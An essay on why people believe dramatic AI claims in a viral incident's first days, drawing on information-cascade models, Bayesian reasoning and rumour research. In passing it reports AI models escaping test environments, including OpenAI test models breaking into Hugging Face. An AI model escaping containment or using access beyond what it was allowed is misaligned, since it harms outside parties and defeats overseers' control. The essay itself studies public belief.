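# How People Come to Believe Dramatic AI Claims in the First Days of a Viral Incident

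## What counts as a viral AI incident and why early judgement is hard

A viral AI incident is an event or claim about artificial intelligence that reaches a mass audience within hours or days, before anyone has finished checking it independently. Most involve a capability claim, which is a statement about what an AI system can do or what it did without human direction. Whether the claim proves true, false or partly true, people form a view of it during the "first hours", the period between its first wide spread and the first independent check. This period usually lasts up to two days.

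A viral AI incident differs from an "AI incident" as safety researchers use the term. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI harms that Reddit users describe, counts more than 17,000 incidents in the OECD's monitor, which draws on international news, and more than 1,600 reports in the crowdsourced AI Incident Database. Few of those can have reached a mass audience. A viral AI incident also doesn't have to involve harm, and can be something like a mathematical proof.

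### Four kinds of incident

A demonstration shows the public how an AI system behaves. Moltbook, for example, a forum for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), opened in January 2026 and became famous within days through screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete (Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). A report of misbehaviour describes a system doing something its makers or users did not want. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

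An insider's warning comes from someone who works at an AI company or in AI research and so may have evidence the public lacks. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in posts that accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The fourth kind is a scientific result. Also on September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which Live Science covered in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

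Some of these are harder to check than others. Anyone with the right software can rerun a computer-checked proof, though the proof alone doesn't show how much of the work people steered. No test available today could confirm or refute a warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Why outsiders cannot check quickly

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a free web page in November 2022, millions of people tried it within days and could compare what they had heard with what they saw. Many of the claims that go viral now concern models that outsiders cannot use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead, so their staff are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Some models are never released. One of the models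 involved in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype, and OpenAI (2026) deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted research access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can repeat the behaviour only on OpenAI's terms.

Even people with access to the model can reach different conclusions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose a model gives an alarming reply once in 200 runs. A sceptic who tries the prompt 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that reply, and may wrongly call the report a fake. An enthusiast who tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly see the reply at least once, and can post only that one. Neither has lied, but the public still doesn't know how often the model gives the alarming reply, which is the information it needs.

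Another difficulty is establishing provenance, meaning who or what produced a post, screenshot or result, and by what steps. A screenshot alone can't prove where its text came from. Fortune (2026) reported that one researcher investigated the most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. The researcher found that two were linked to human accounts marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Even a genuine post was weak evidence of who wrote it, because a security hole let people post as any agent on the site.

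The company with the best evidence about an incident often stands to gain or lose from what that evidence shows. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's account followed on July 21, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI was best placed to identify the models, but the answer would embarrass it. A company may also benefit from an alarming story. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a frighteningly capable model may impress investors even as it alarms regulators. An outsider who knows only that a company has a stake therefore cannot tell whether its account is more likely to exaggerate the incident or play it down. Outside review helps if the reviewers can choose what to examine. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess how its models had behaved,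 and both plan to publish the terms of their engagement and the scope of their evaluation with the findings. Readers will need those details because a narrow scope can leave out the most important evidence.

### Reach, attention, belief, attitude and action

The post's view count is visible from the first minute, while the facts are still unavailable. The count measures reach, though journalists often treat it as a measure of opinion. Reach, attention, belief in the claim, attitude to AI in general, and action are five different things that need separate names.

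Reach is how many times a post or story appeared in front of someone. According to X's *About view counts*, every logged-in user who views a post adds a view, including the author, and someone who views it on the web and then on a phone adds two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) used the right unit for Coxon's resignation post, "over 110 million views", but the Associated Press story carried by MPR News reported that the posts reached more than 100 million *people* overnight. There could be far fewer people than views. If the average reader saw the post four times, 110 million views would come from 27.5 million accounts.

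*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figure as views near the top, but later treats "over 100 million accounts" as evidence that the public is ready to hear about extinction. Lichtenberg also correctly cautions that the size of the audience is no evidence that the warning is more credible than earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's figure is roughly a hundred times Sharma's, but that does not show that Coxon had more evidence.

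Attention is what people do once they see a post, such as reading it, replying to it or arguing about it. Researchers usually measure it by collecting posts, which come only from people who chose to write them. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The tone grew more critical over that time, mostly because different people were tweeting, not because people had changed their minds. People in programming and mathematical jobs joined early and tended to be positive, while people whose work centred on writing arrived later and were more sceptical.

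Another problem with counting posts is deciding which ones to count. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts on AI harms from 5.7 million on Reddit. When they checked a sample by hand, 70% of the flagged posts described such a harm. They treat the collection as noisy traces useful for early warning, not as a measure of public opinion, partly because Reddit's users are younger, more educated, and more likely to be male and American than the general population.

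Belief in the claim is how probable a person thinks it is, and measuring it requires asking people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since a person can care a good deal about their third most important issue. But the poll was taken three months before the Coxon post, so later surveys that find many people expecting the worst don't necessarily show new alarm.

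A person's attitude to AI is also different from belief in any single claim, and neither predicts action very well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 27% of Americans use AI every day, yet fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. An analyst could wrongly infer from the usage figure alone that Americans trust AI, or from the answers about supervision alone that they avoid it.

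### How much a screenshot should change a mind

Suppose a reader sees a screenshot in which agents on a website appear to plot against humanity. How far should it move that reader? Probability theory has an exact answer in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the odds.

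Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the agents are plotting unprompted. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the screenshot is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. A reader who started at 0.1% would end at about 1% after seeing the same screenshot, so two people can disagree sharply about an incident without either being unreasonable.

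The ratio of ten is questionable because the claim requires the post to be "unprompted", and the screenshot could have come about in many other ways. Someone may have forged the image or typed the post. The agent's owner may have asked for the post in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and security risks on Moltbook, describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Or the model may have imitated the science fiction in its training data. Each possibility makes the screenshot more probable if the claim is false, which lowers the ratio.

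Selection lowers it much further. People went looking for alarming posts, and others shared the most alarming ones they found, so the reader did not see a random post from the site. The evidence is therefore only that such a screenshot is circulating, which would be almost as likely if the claim were false. If the probability of that is 0.95 when the agents are plotting and 0.90 when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the reader should move from 5% to about 5.3%.

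Volume alone can produce that collapse from ten to nearly one. If one post in 10,000 looks like plotting when the agents are harmless, and ten in 10,000 do when they are not, the ratio for a randomly drawn post is ten. Li reports that Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by January 31, three days after it opened. At that volume, if posts are independent, harmless agents would produce at least one plotting-like post on 98.6% of days, so a reader who sees only the worst post of the day learns almost nothing about whether the agents are harmless. A count would be far more useful, because harmless agents would produce about four such posts a day and plotting agents about 43. Anyone with the full archive could spot that difference.

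How someone selected the evidence therefore matters as much as what it shows, and this applies to more than screenshots. A company that runs a thousand tests can publish only the most impressive result, and employees who see no danger rarely write resignation posts about it. Such selection doesn't make a claim false, but heavily selected evidence gives readers little reason to change their estimate of how likely the claim is. If they thought it was 5% likely before seeing the evidence, their estimate should still be about 5%, not zero.

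Repetition is easy to misjudge in the same way. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, have a combined ratio of a hundred, which would raise the reader's probability estimate from 5% to 84%. A hundred accounts posting the same screenshot still provide only one piece of evidence, but someone seeing the posts on a phone can mistake them for a hundred separate pieces.

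Few people do this arithmetic in the first hours, and there are four main explanations of what they do instead. They may copy one another, each trusting what the crowd seems to believe over their own private signal, the evidence they have apart from what others say or do. They may engage in collective sensemaking, working out together what is happening from partial evidence. Some may undergo a conversion, which changes their commitments and identity as well as a single belief. Or they may be responding to what reaches them, which is sometimes real news and sometimes promotion. Evidence can help distinguish these explanations by showing whether people set aside good evidence of their own, whether a crowd's account grows more accurate over time or only more uniform, whether the change of mind outlasts the news and survives a correction, and whether the dramatic claims came true and insiders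 judged them better than everyone else.

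## The view that people copy one another

Someone who comes across a startling claim about AI usually has little evidence of their own, but can see that thousands of others have shared it. Copying them is often sensible, because some of them may know something. In the early 1990s, economists published two independent models of how such copying can lead a whole population into error, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Both describe an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own private signals.

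### How a cascade starts

In the simplest case, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim about AI that is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has one private signal, which points to the right answer with a probability *p* above one half. Everyone can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. They all apply Bayes' rule correctly, care only about being right, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

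Take three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, with *p* = 0.6. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she accepts the claim, Bob can tell that her signal supported it. If his own signal also supports the claim, he accepts it. If his signal contradicts hers, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose that Ann and Bob have both accepted the claim, and that Carol's own signal is against it. If the claim is true, the probability that Ann and Bob both accept it is 0.48. (Both get favourable signals with probability 0.36, and with probability 0.12 only Ann does but Bob's coin lands on "accept".) If the claim is false, the probability is 0.28. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.28, or about 1.71. Carol's contrary signal has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 1.14 to 1, a probability of 53%, so Carol accepts the claim against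 her own evidence.

Carol would have accepted it whatever her signal was, so Dan, the next person, learns nothing new from her choice. Like Carol, he has Ann's choice, Bob's choice and his own signal, and he accepts for the same reason, as does everyone after him. A million people can agree based on two people's evidence, or on one person's evidence and a coin toss.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel and Carol decides as if she were first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice is two ahead of the other. With *p* = 0.6, fewer than one group in a thousand would still have no cascade after ten people.

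In Banerjee's introductory example, diners choose between two restaurants, initially believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. If the first diner picks A, the second does too, even with a signal favouring B, because the two diners' signals cancel and leave the original 51% in favour of A. In Banerjee's full model, people choose any point on a continuous scale, and some have no signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, that cascades still form in this model because only the exact answer earns a reward, so moving even slightly away from a predecessor's choice gives up the chance that the predecessor was exactly right.

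### How often the crowd is wrong

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the claim is true. The first two people both accept it with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2 and both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is the probability that both reject divided by the probability that they agree at all:

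chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* = 0.6, this is 0.56/1.52, or 36.8%. With *p* = 0.7, it is 0.39/1.58, or 24.7%. The 1992 paper gives the formula for the first *n* people, with an extra factor that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The 2021 survey gives the matching formula for a correct cascade, *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], and the two add up to 1.

| Accuracy of each private signal | Each person decides alone: chance of error | Cascade: chance of error | Majority of 100 pooled signals: chance of error |
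|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 36.8% | about 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 24.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.0% | under 0.01% |

Copying is only slightly more accurate than deciding alone, because people keep most of their evidence to themselves. If 100 people with 60% accurate signals published their evidence instead of their verdicts, and everyone followed the majority, the chance of error would fall to about 2%.

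A small difference in expertise can make matters worse. Suppose Ann's signal is 61% accurate and everyone else's is 60% accurate. Bob defers to Ann even when his own signal conflicts with hers, and so does everyone after him. The crowd is wrong 39% of the time, more often than if Ann had known no more than the others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call someone in Ann's position a fashion leader. According to the 2021 survey, some courts, such as the ancient Sanhedrin and US Navy courts, have tried to avoid the problem by having their most junior members vote first. Viral AI incidents often start with an insider's post, so the order is reversed.

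### Why cascades break

A cascade with a million followers is no better supported than it was after two people. Suppose an independent check publicly turns up contrary evidence that is only as strong as one private signal. The odds on the claim drop from about 1.71 to about 1.14. The next person whose private signal is against the claim arrives at odds of 0.76 and rejects it, while someone with a favourable signal still accepts it. The cascade is over because people are using their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that even public evidence slightly weaker than a single private signal is enough to end a cascade.

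They also worked out how much such releases help. With 75% accurate signals and no public evidence, 81% of cascades are correct. If one public signal arrives, on average, for every 1,000 people, that rises to 86%, and with ten it reaches 98%. But weak public evidence that arrives before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because people follow it as they would a fashion leader. In their example, early reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol set off a craze, which ended when a study contradicted them.

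Strong private evidence can also break a cascade. When *p* = 0.6, anyone with a signal more than 63% accurate should trust it over the crowd. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a lasting wrong herd is possible only if there is a limit on how strong private signals can be. Without a limit, someone with good enough evidence eventually goes against the crowd, and others learn from it. But Smith and Sørensen also proved that where a correct herd is inevitable, the average time before it starts is infinite unless some signals are conclusive. So even if a few engineers have seen the logs, their evidence may not correct a false AI claim in the first hours.

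The same paper and its published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000), also cover people who want different things. Another possible outcome in that case is what Smith and Sørensen call "confounded learning", in which the history of choices offers no decisive lesson to anyone and people of each type stay split between the two options. Something similar could happen if some people share a claim about AI because it alarms them and others because it excites them. Their shares would look alike, so outsiders would struggle to infer what any of them knew.

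### Counting copied opinions as independent

The information cascade model doesn't easily explain why many people who fall for a false story are certain of it. Everyone in the model knows that the others may be copying, so seeing a million people accept a claim makes them no surer than seeing two. If such a crowd is wrong 40% of the time, its members can't be more than 60% confident on average.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, explain this by changing one assumption. In their model, people treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. If 100 people walk into restaurant A, a fully rational observer infers at most two signals in its favour, while a naive one infers 100. If each signal is 60% accurate, ten acceptances would make the naive observer 98% sure of a claim when only about 63% confidence is justified.

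The error also gives the earliest people enormous influence. Suppose each person announces a belief that combines their own signal with everything they have inferred from others. The third person counts the first person's signal twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, the fifth eight times, and the tenth 256 times. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive groups became fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time, in a setting where rational groups always end up right. Some naive people would do better if they ignored what others think.

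*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) tested 168 students at University College London to see whether real people make this mistake. A computer tossed 100 virtual coins for each participant, whose private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails. Participants saw earlier participants' estimates, then estimated the total of all the signals so far, including their own. When people moved one at a time, they only had to add their own signal to the last estimate, and they did so in 75% of cases. On average they earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they could have earned by ignoring everyone else.

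Then the experimenters had four people give their estimates at the same time. Each second-round estimate included all four signals from the first round, so anyone adding up those estimates would count each signal four times. Participants needed to subtract the surplus, but they did so in only about 35% of cases in the third round and 10% in later ones. On average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. This is the more worrying result for social media, where many people post at the same time after reading the same few posts. People on X also lack the complete record that participants had of who said what in each round.

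### What happens in the laboratory

Most cascade experiments stay closer to the original model. Anderson and Holt (1997) turned that model into a game with two urns. One urn contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained one marked *a* and two marked *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six participants took turns to draw a ball from it in private and announce which urn they thought it was. Each draw therefore had a two-thirds chance of indicating the correct urn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

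But many participants refused to join in. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report that Anderson and Holt's participants went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own draw contradicted it. They then tested longer runs, with groups of 20 and 40. Cascades formed in every sequence, but only eight of the 116 sequences with 40 people contained one that lasted to the end. The rest collapsed and often formed again. In 84% of collapses, the person who broke the cascade had a draw that contradicted it, so the others could learn something from the break. Most reversals took the group from the wrong answer to the right one.

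Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that people trust their own signals too much. A rational player should abandon a signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant waited until the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1. Most participants failed to follow others when doing so was the better choice.

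Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller error when they reanalysed the data in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that study. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the results, although participants had known the true figures. Using the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, they found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Participants became more likely than not to abandon their own signal once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, down from 68% in the original. They still relied on their own signals more than they should have, but the cost was modest. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid. Carol's signal had a 53% chance of being wrong, so on either estimate most participants in her place would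 have trusted it and prevented the cascade.

People are therefore less ready to give up their own evidence than the pure model predicts. Whether that applies to viral AI incidents depends on how much evidence people have. A participant who has just drawn a ball knows exactly how reliable the draw is and that it is as good as anyone else's. A person reading about an unreleased AI model has nothing comparable and may well rely more on the crowd, but copying then suppresses very little information. The loss is serious when people who know something, such as an engineer who has run the AI model, go along with the crowd and keep their evidence to themselves.

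Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested another of the theory's claims, that early accidents decide what succeeds. They ran several independent copies of an online music market in which visitors could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have topped every chart. According to the 2021 survey, the correlation between the charts was very low, though positive, so quality had some effect, but a song could be a hit in one market and not in another. A single success is therefore a poor guide to how the same song, or post, would do a second time. The experiment does not prove that people set aside their own judgement, because someone may simply enjoy listening to what others are listening to.

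People behave similarly when the stakes are far higher. In a study cited by Bikhchandani and colleagues, patients waiting for a kidney transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. An earlier patient may have refused for a personal reason, but the next one knows only that the kidney was refused.

### Repetition and the cost of doubting

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes a broader process. In an availability cascade, a belief gains plausibility because people keep repeating it, and fear of disapproval discourages them from openly doubting it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each repetition makes examples easier to recall. Unlike Carol, people in an availability cascade don't need to reason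 about what others know. Hearing about rogue AI five times in a morning may be enough to make it feel more likely.

The second half of the theory concerns reputation. People may profess a belief they don't hold, or stay quiet about a doubt, to avoid losing others' approval. Public opinion then looks more united than private opinion is. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", who deliberately start or feed such a cascade for their own ends. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, added a form of social pressure to the laboratory game by rewarding participants for conforming to one another's reports, and observed substantial cascades.

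A correction that offers a little new evidence should break an information cascade of any size, but Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that conformity based on social penalties becomes harder to break as more people join. People who doubt the claim may already have the evidence but stay silent until someone else speaks first. Researchers could tell the two kinds of conformity apart by comparing what people post under their own names with what they say in an anonymous survey. If people repeat the claim in both, fear of disapproval can't be the main reason.

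### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the obvious case for testing these ideas, because earlier insiders had issued similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives and wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon said Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

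The post had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's. Lichtenberg and Axios both report the first figure, though they may have taken it from the same counter on X. The other two figures come from Lichtenberg alone, but even if they were several times too low, the post would still have had far more views.

Lichtenberg suggests that a cascade may explain part of it. An early post can cross some threshold of visibility because of an algorithm's timing or because the right accounts shared it first, while an almost identical post doesn't. The music markets make this plausible. But the view count can't show that a cascade happened, because seeing a post isn't a choice. Reposts are closer to the choices in the model, but using them to show a cascade would also require timestamps and a record of what each person had seen before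 deciding whether to repost.

#### Were the endorsements independent?

Colleagues' endorsements made Coxon's warning more persuasive. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a supporting thread in a personal capacity. Joe Benton, also an Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

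They all posted in response to Coxon, so the timing was not independent, but they probably held their opinions already. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies by Lichtenberg's count, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's, had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 10% chance on human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI, so Hubinger could have reached a similar figure without Coxon's post.

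Even so, people who work in the same company see the same internal results and talk to one another. Suppose each of the four insiders' statements is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the statements were fully independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 81, and a reader who gave the danger a 5% chance of being real should raise that to 81%. If all four relied on the same evidence, the ratio would stay at three, and the reader should go only to about 14%. The right answer is somewhere in between, probably well below 81%. It is lower still because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to join in.

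The endorsements are much better evidence for a narrower claim, that some people who build these systems believe the systems could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks were describing their own beliefs, and agreeing in public carried some risk to their careers because Anthropic was about to sell shares. Axios reported that some readers still saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing. If other readers conclude from the career risk that the two were sincere, they still have no more evidence that the two were right.

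#### The political response and a primed audience

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Sanders argued that the people building the technology admitted the danger themselves, and followers of a fashion leader reason the same way. But *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that he had already called for AI regulation, so the post gave him new support for an existing position. Politicians can also respond to public attention without changing their beliefs.

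A rival explanation is that the audience had changed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI in May 2023, there was no public backlash for his warning to join, but there was one by September 2026. Lichtenberg cites polls in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and at least 71% opposed one in their own area. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects in the first three months of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments, so Coxon had recent events to point to.

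Sharma's post fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. It appeared in February 2026, just as opinion on data centres was turning, yet it spread far less. Perhaps the backlash took a few more months to build, or perhaps the summer's escapes mattered more. Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of fear of AI, since people can be angry about electricity bills without believing that AI will kill everyone. Still, existing distrust can help start a cascade, because people who already distrust AI companies need less persuasion to share the first alarming post, and the number of shares then encourages others.

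With one enormous success and a handful of earlier warnings, nobody can say how much the audience contributed and how much was chance and copying. Comparing Coxon's post with other warnings from the same week would help, because the audience was the same. Nolan mentions one such warning, a blog post that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on the Sunday before, which called racing towards self-improving AI risky. If several similar warnings spread widely that week, the audience is the better explanation. If only Coxon's did, chance and copying look more important, though the difference could also be that a resignation makes a better story than a blog post.

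None of this is evidence against what Coxon said. A cascade can spread a true claim, and in the basic model it does so more often than not (63% of the time when signals are 60% accurate). Lichtenberg makes the same point about Kuran and Sunstein's theory, which works equally well for true and false warnings. If millions of people copied one another, their number is weak evidence for the claim, which remains about as likely as the original evidence made it.

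The basic model also assumes that people see one another's choices but never hear the reasons for them. Marks gave reasons that anyone on X could read, including that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments. Readers could check the escapes against the companies' own disclosures. A reply with evidence lets other people test a verdict, which a bare repost doesn't. In the version of the model where everyone can see everyone else's signals, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer.

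## The view that crowds are working out what happened

People who discuss a startling event online ask who else has seen it, propose explanations, post links and point out mistakes, as well as copying or rejecting one another's verdicts. Much of this collective sensemaking takes the form of rumour, meaning unverified statements that circulate as people try to understand an unclear situation. Such a rumour may be true. Passing it on can be reasonable because confirmation may come too late to be useful, and because telling other people is one way to find out whether they know better.

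### Why rumours start and how they change

*The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, grew out of work on rumours in wartime America. It proposed a simple law:

amount of rumour varies with importance × ambiguity

Importance is how much the subject matters to the people talking, and ambiguity is how unclear the evidence is. Allport and Postman multiply the two, so there is no rumour if either is zero. Their example was that Americans wouldn't spread rumours about the price of camels in Afghanistan, since few of them cared about it. In a viral AI incident, both importance and ambiguity are usually high.

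Allport and Postman also studied how retelling changes a story. One person described a picture to someone who hadn't seen it, who described it to the next person, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, which they called levelling. The remaining details became more prominent (sharpening), and people changed them to fit their expectations (assimilation). One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the trials with that picture, someone in the chain said the Black man was holding the razor.

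Later research supported parts of this account. In a 1955 field experiment, Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick planted a rumour at a girls' school, then had the head remove pupils from class without explanation, which the rumour could account for. Talk spread further where the event mattered more to the pupils, as the law predicts, but the planted story showed little of the distortion seen in the laboratory. Ralph Rosnow reviewed the field in 1991 and found that anxiety predicted the spread of rumours better than ambiguity did, and that people were more likely to pass on rumours they believed.

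The claim that retelling distorts a story held up less well. Allport and Postman's participants heard the description once, from one person, and had no reason to care about it. Soldiers discussing where the army will send them next can ask questions and compare several versions. Theodore Caplow, who recorded rumours in a US Army unit in the Pacific, reported in 1947 that most were accurate and that they didn't become less accurate as they spread.

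Tamotsu Shibutani built a theory on cases like these. He had studied rumours in the camps where the US government interned him and other Japanese Americans during the Second World War. *Improvised News* (1966) describes rumour as what people produce "by pooling their intellectual resources" when they want more news than official channels supply. Some bring information, others interpret it, and sceptics ask for proof. Shibutani thought this worked well while people were only moderately excited, but that under intense excitement they lowered their standards and accepted whatever suited the mood. This is a serious qualification when applying the theory to the first hours of a viral AI incident.

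Prashant Bordia and Nicholas DiFonzo (2004) looked for this division of labour in online discussions of 14 rumours. Attempts to explain or interpret the rumour were the most common kind of statement, and participants tended to present a rumour, evaluate it and then lose interest. In *Rumor Psychology* (2007) they concluded that groups get closer to the truth when members want to be accurate, can reach someone who knows, and expect one another to provide evidence. Office rumours often meet those conditions and are often right, but a stranger looking at a screenshot from an AI forum has no easy way to ask the agent's owner.

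### What crowds did in real crises

Kate Starbird and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, analysed more than 10 million tweets from the week after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, and followed three false rumours. For every tweet correcting the story that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the race, about 44 repeated it. An eight-year-old boy had in fact died among the spectators. The ratio of repetitions to corrections was 18 to 1 for a theory that blamed the attack on private military contractors or Navy SEALs, and 5 to 1 for the accusation that Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers.

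These ratios seem to count heavily against the sensemaking view, but they probably overstate how many people stayed wrong, because someone who learns that a story is false and stops sharing it leaves no tweet to count. Marcelo Mendoza, Barbara Poblete and Carlos Castillo found more support for the view in their study of the 2010 Chilean earthquake. Twitter users questioned and denied false rumours much more often than true reports, so their replies contained some information about which reports were true.

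Arkaitz Zubiaga and colleagues (2016) examined 330 rumour threads, containing 4,842 tweets, from nine news events. Of these rumours, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified. The true rumours took a median of about two hours to resolve, and the false ones took more than 14 hours. Until then, people tended to support a rumour whether or not it was true, and denials became common only after someone had debunked it. This suggests that the crowd waits for a reliable source and then mostly accepts its findings, rather than working out the answer for itself.

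The gap between two hours and 14 suggests, as a rule of thumb, that breaking news deserves more doubt the longer it goes unconfirmed. Applying this rule to AI claims would be risky. One witness or official can confirm an explosion, but often only the company can confirm what its unreleased model did, and it may wait to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

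In the best-known study of false news, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving some 3 million people, from 2006 to 2017. All the chains concerned stories that fact-checkers had ruled true, false or mixed. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference remained when the researchers removed automated accounts. They suggested that novelty was part of the reason, since false stories differed more from what users had recently seen.

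Many people took the study to mean that false stories spread differently from true ones, reaching deeper into the network from person to person. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, comparing true and false chains of the same size, the differences in depth, breadth and speed almost vanished. False stories still produced larger chains, so the original finding that they reach more people stands, but they can't be recognised by the shape of their spread. Their larger chains can be explained by each person who saw a false story being slightly more likely to share it. The study's sample also leaves out stories that fact-checkers ignored, including most of the dull, true news that people share every day.

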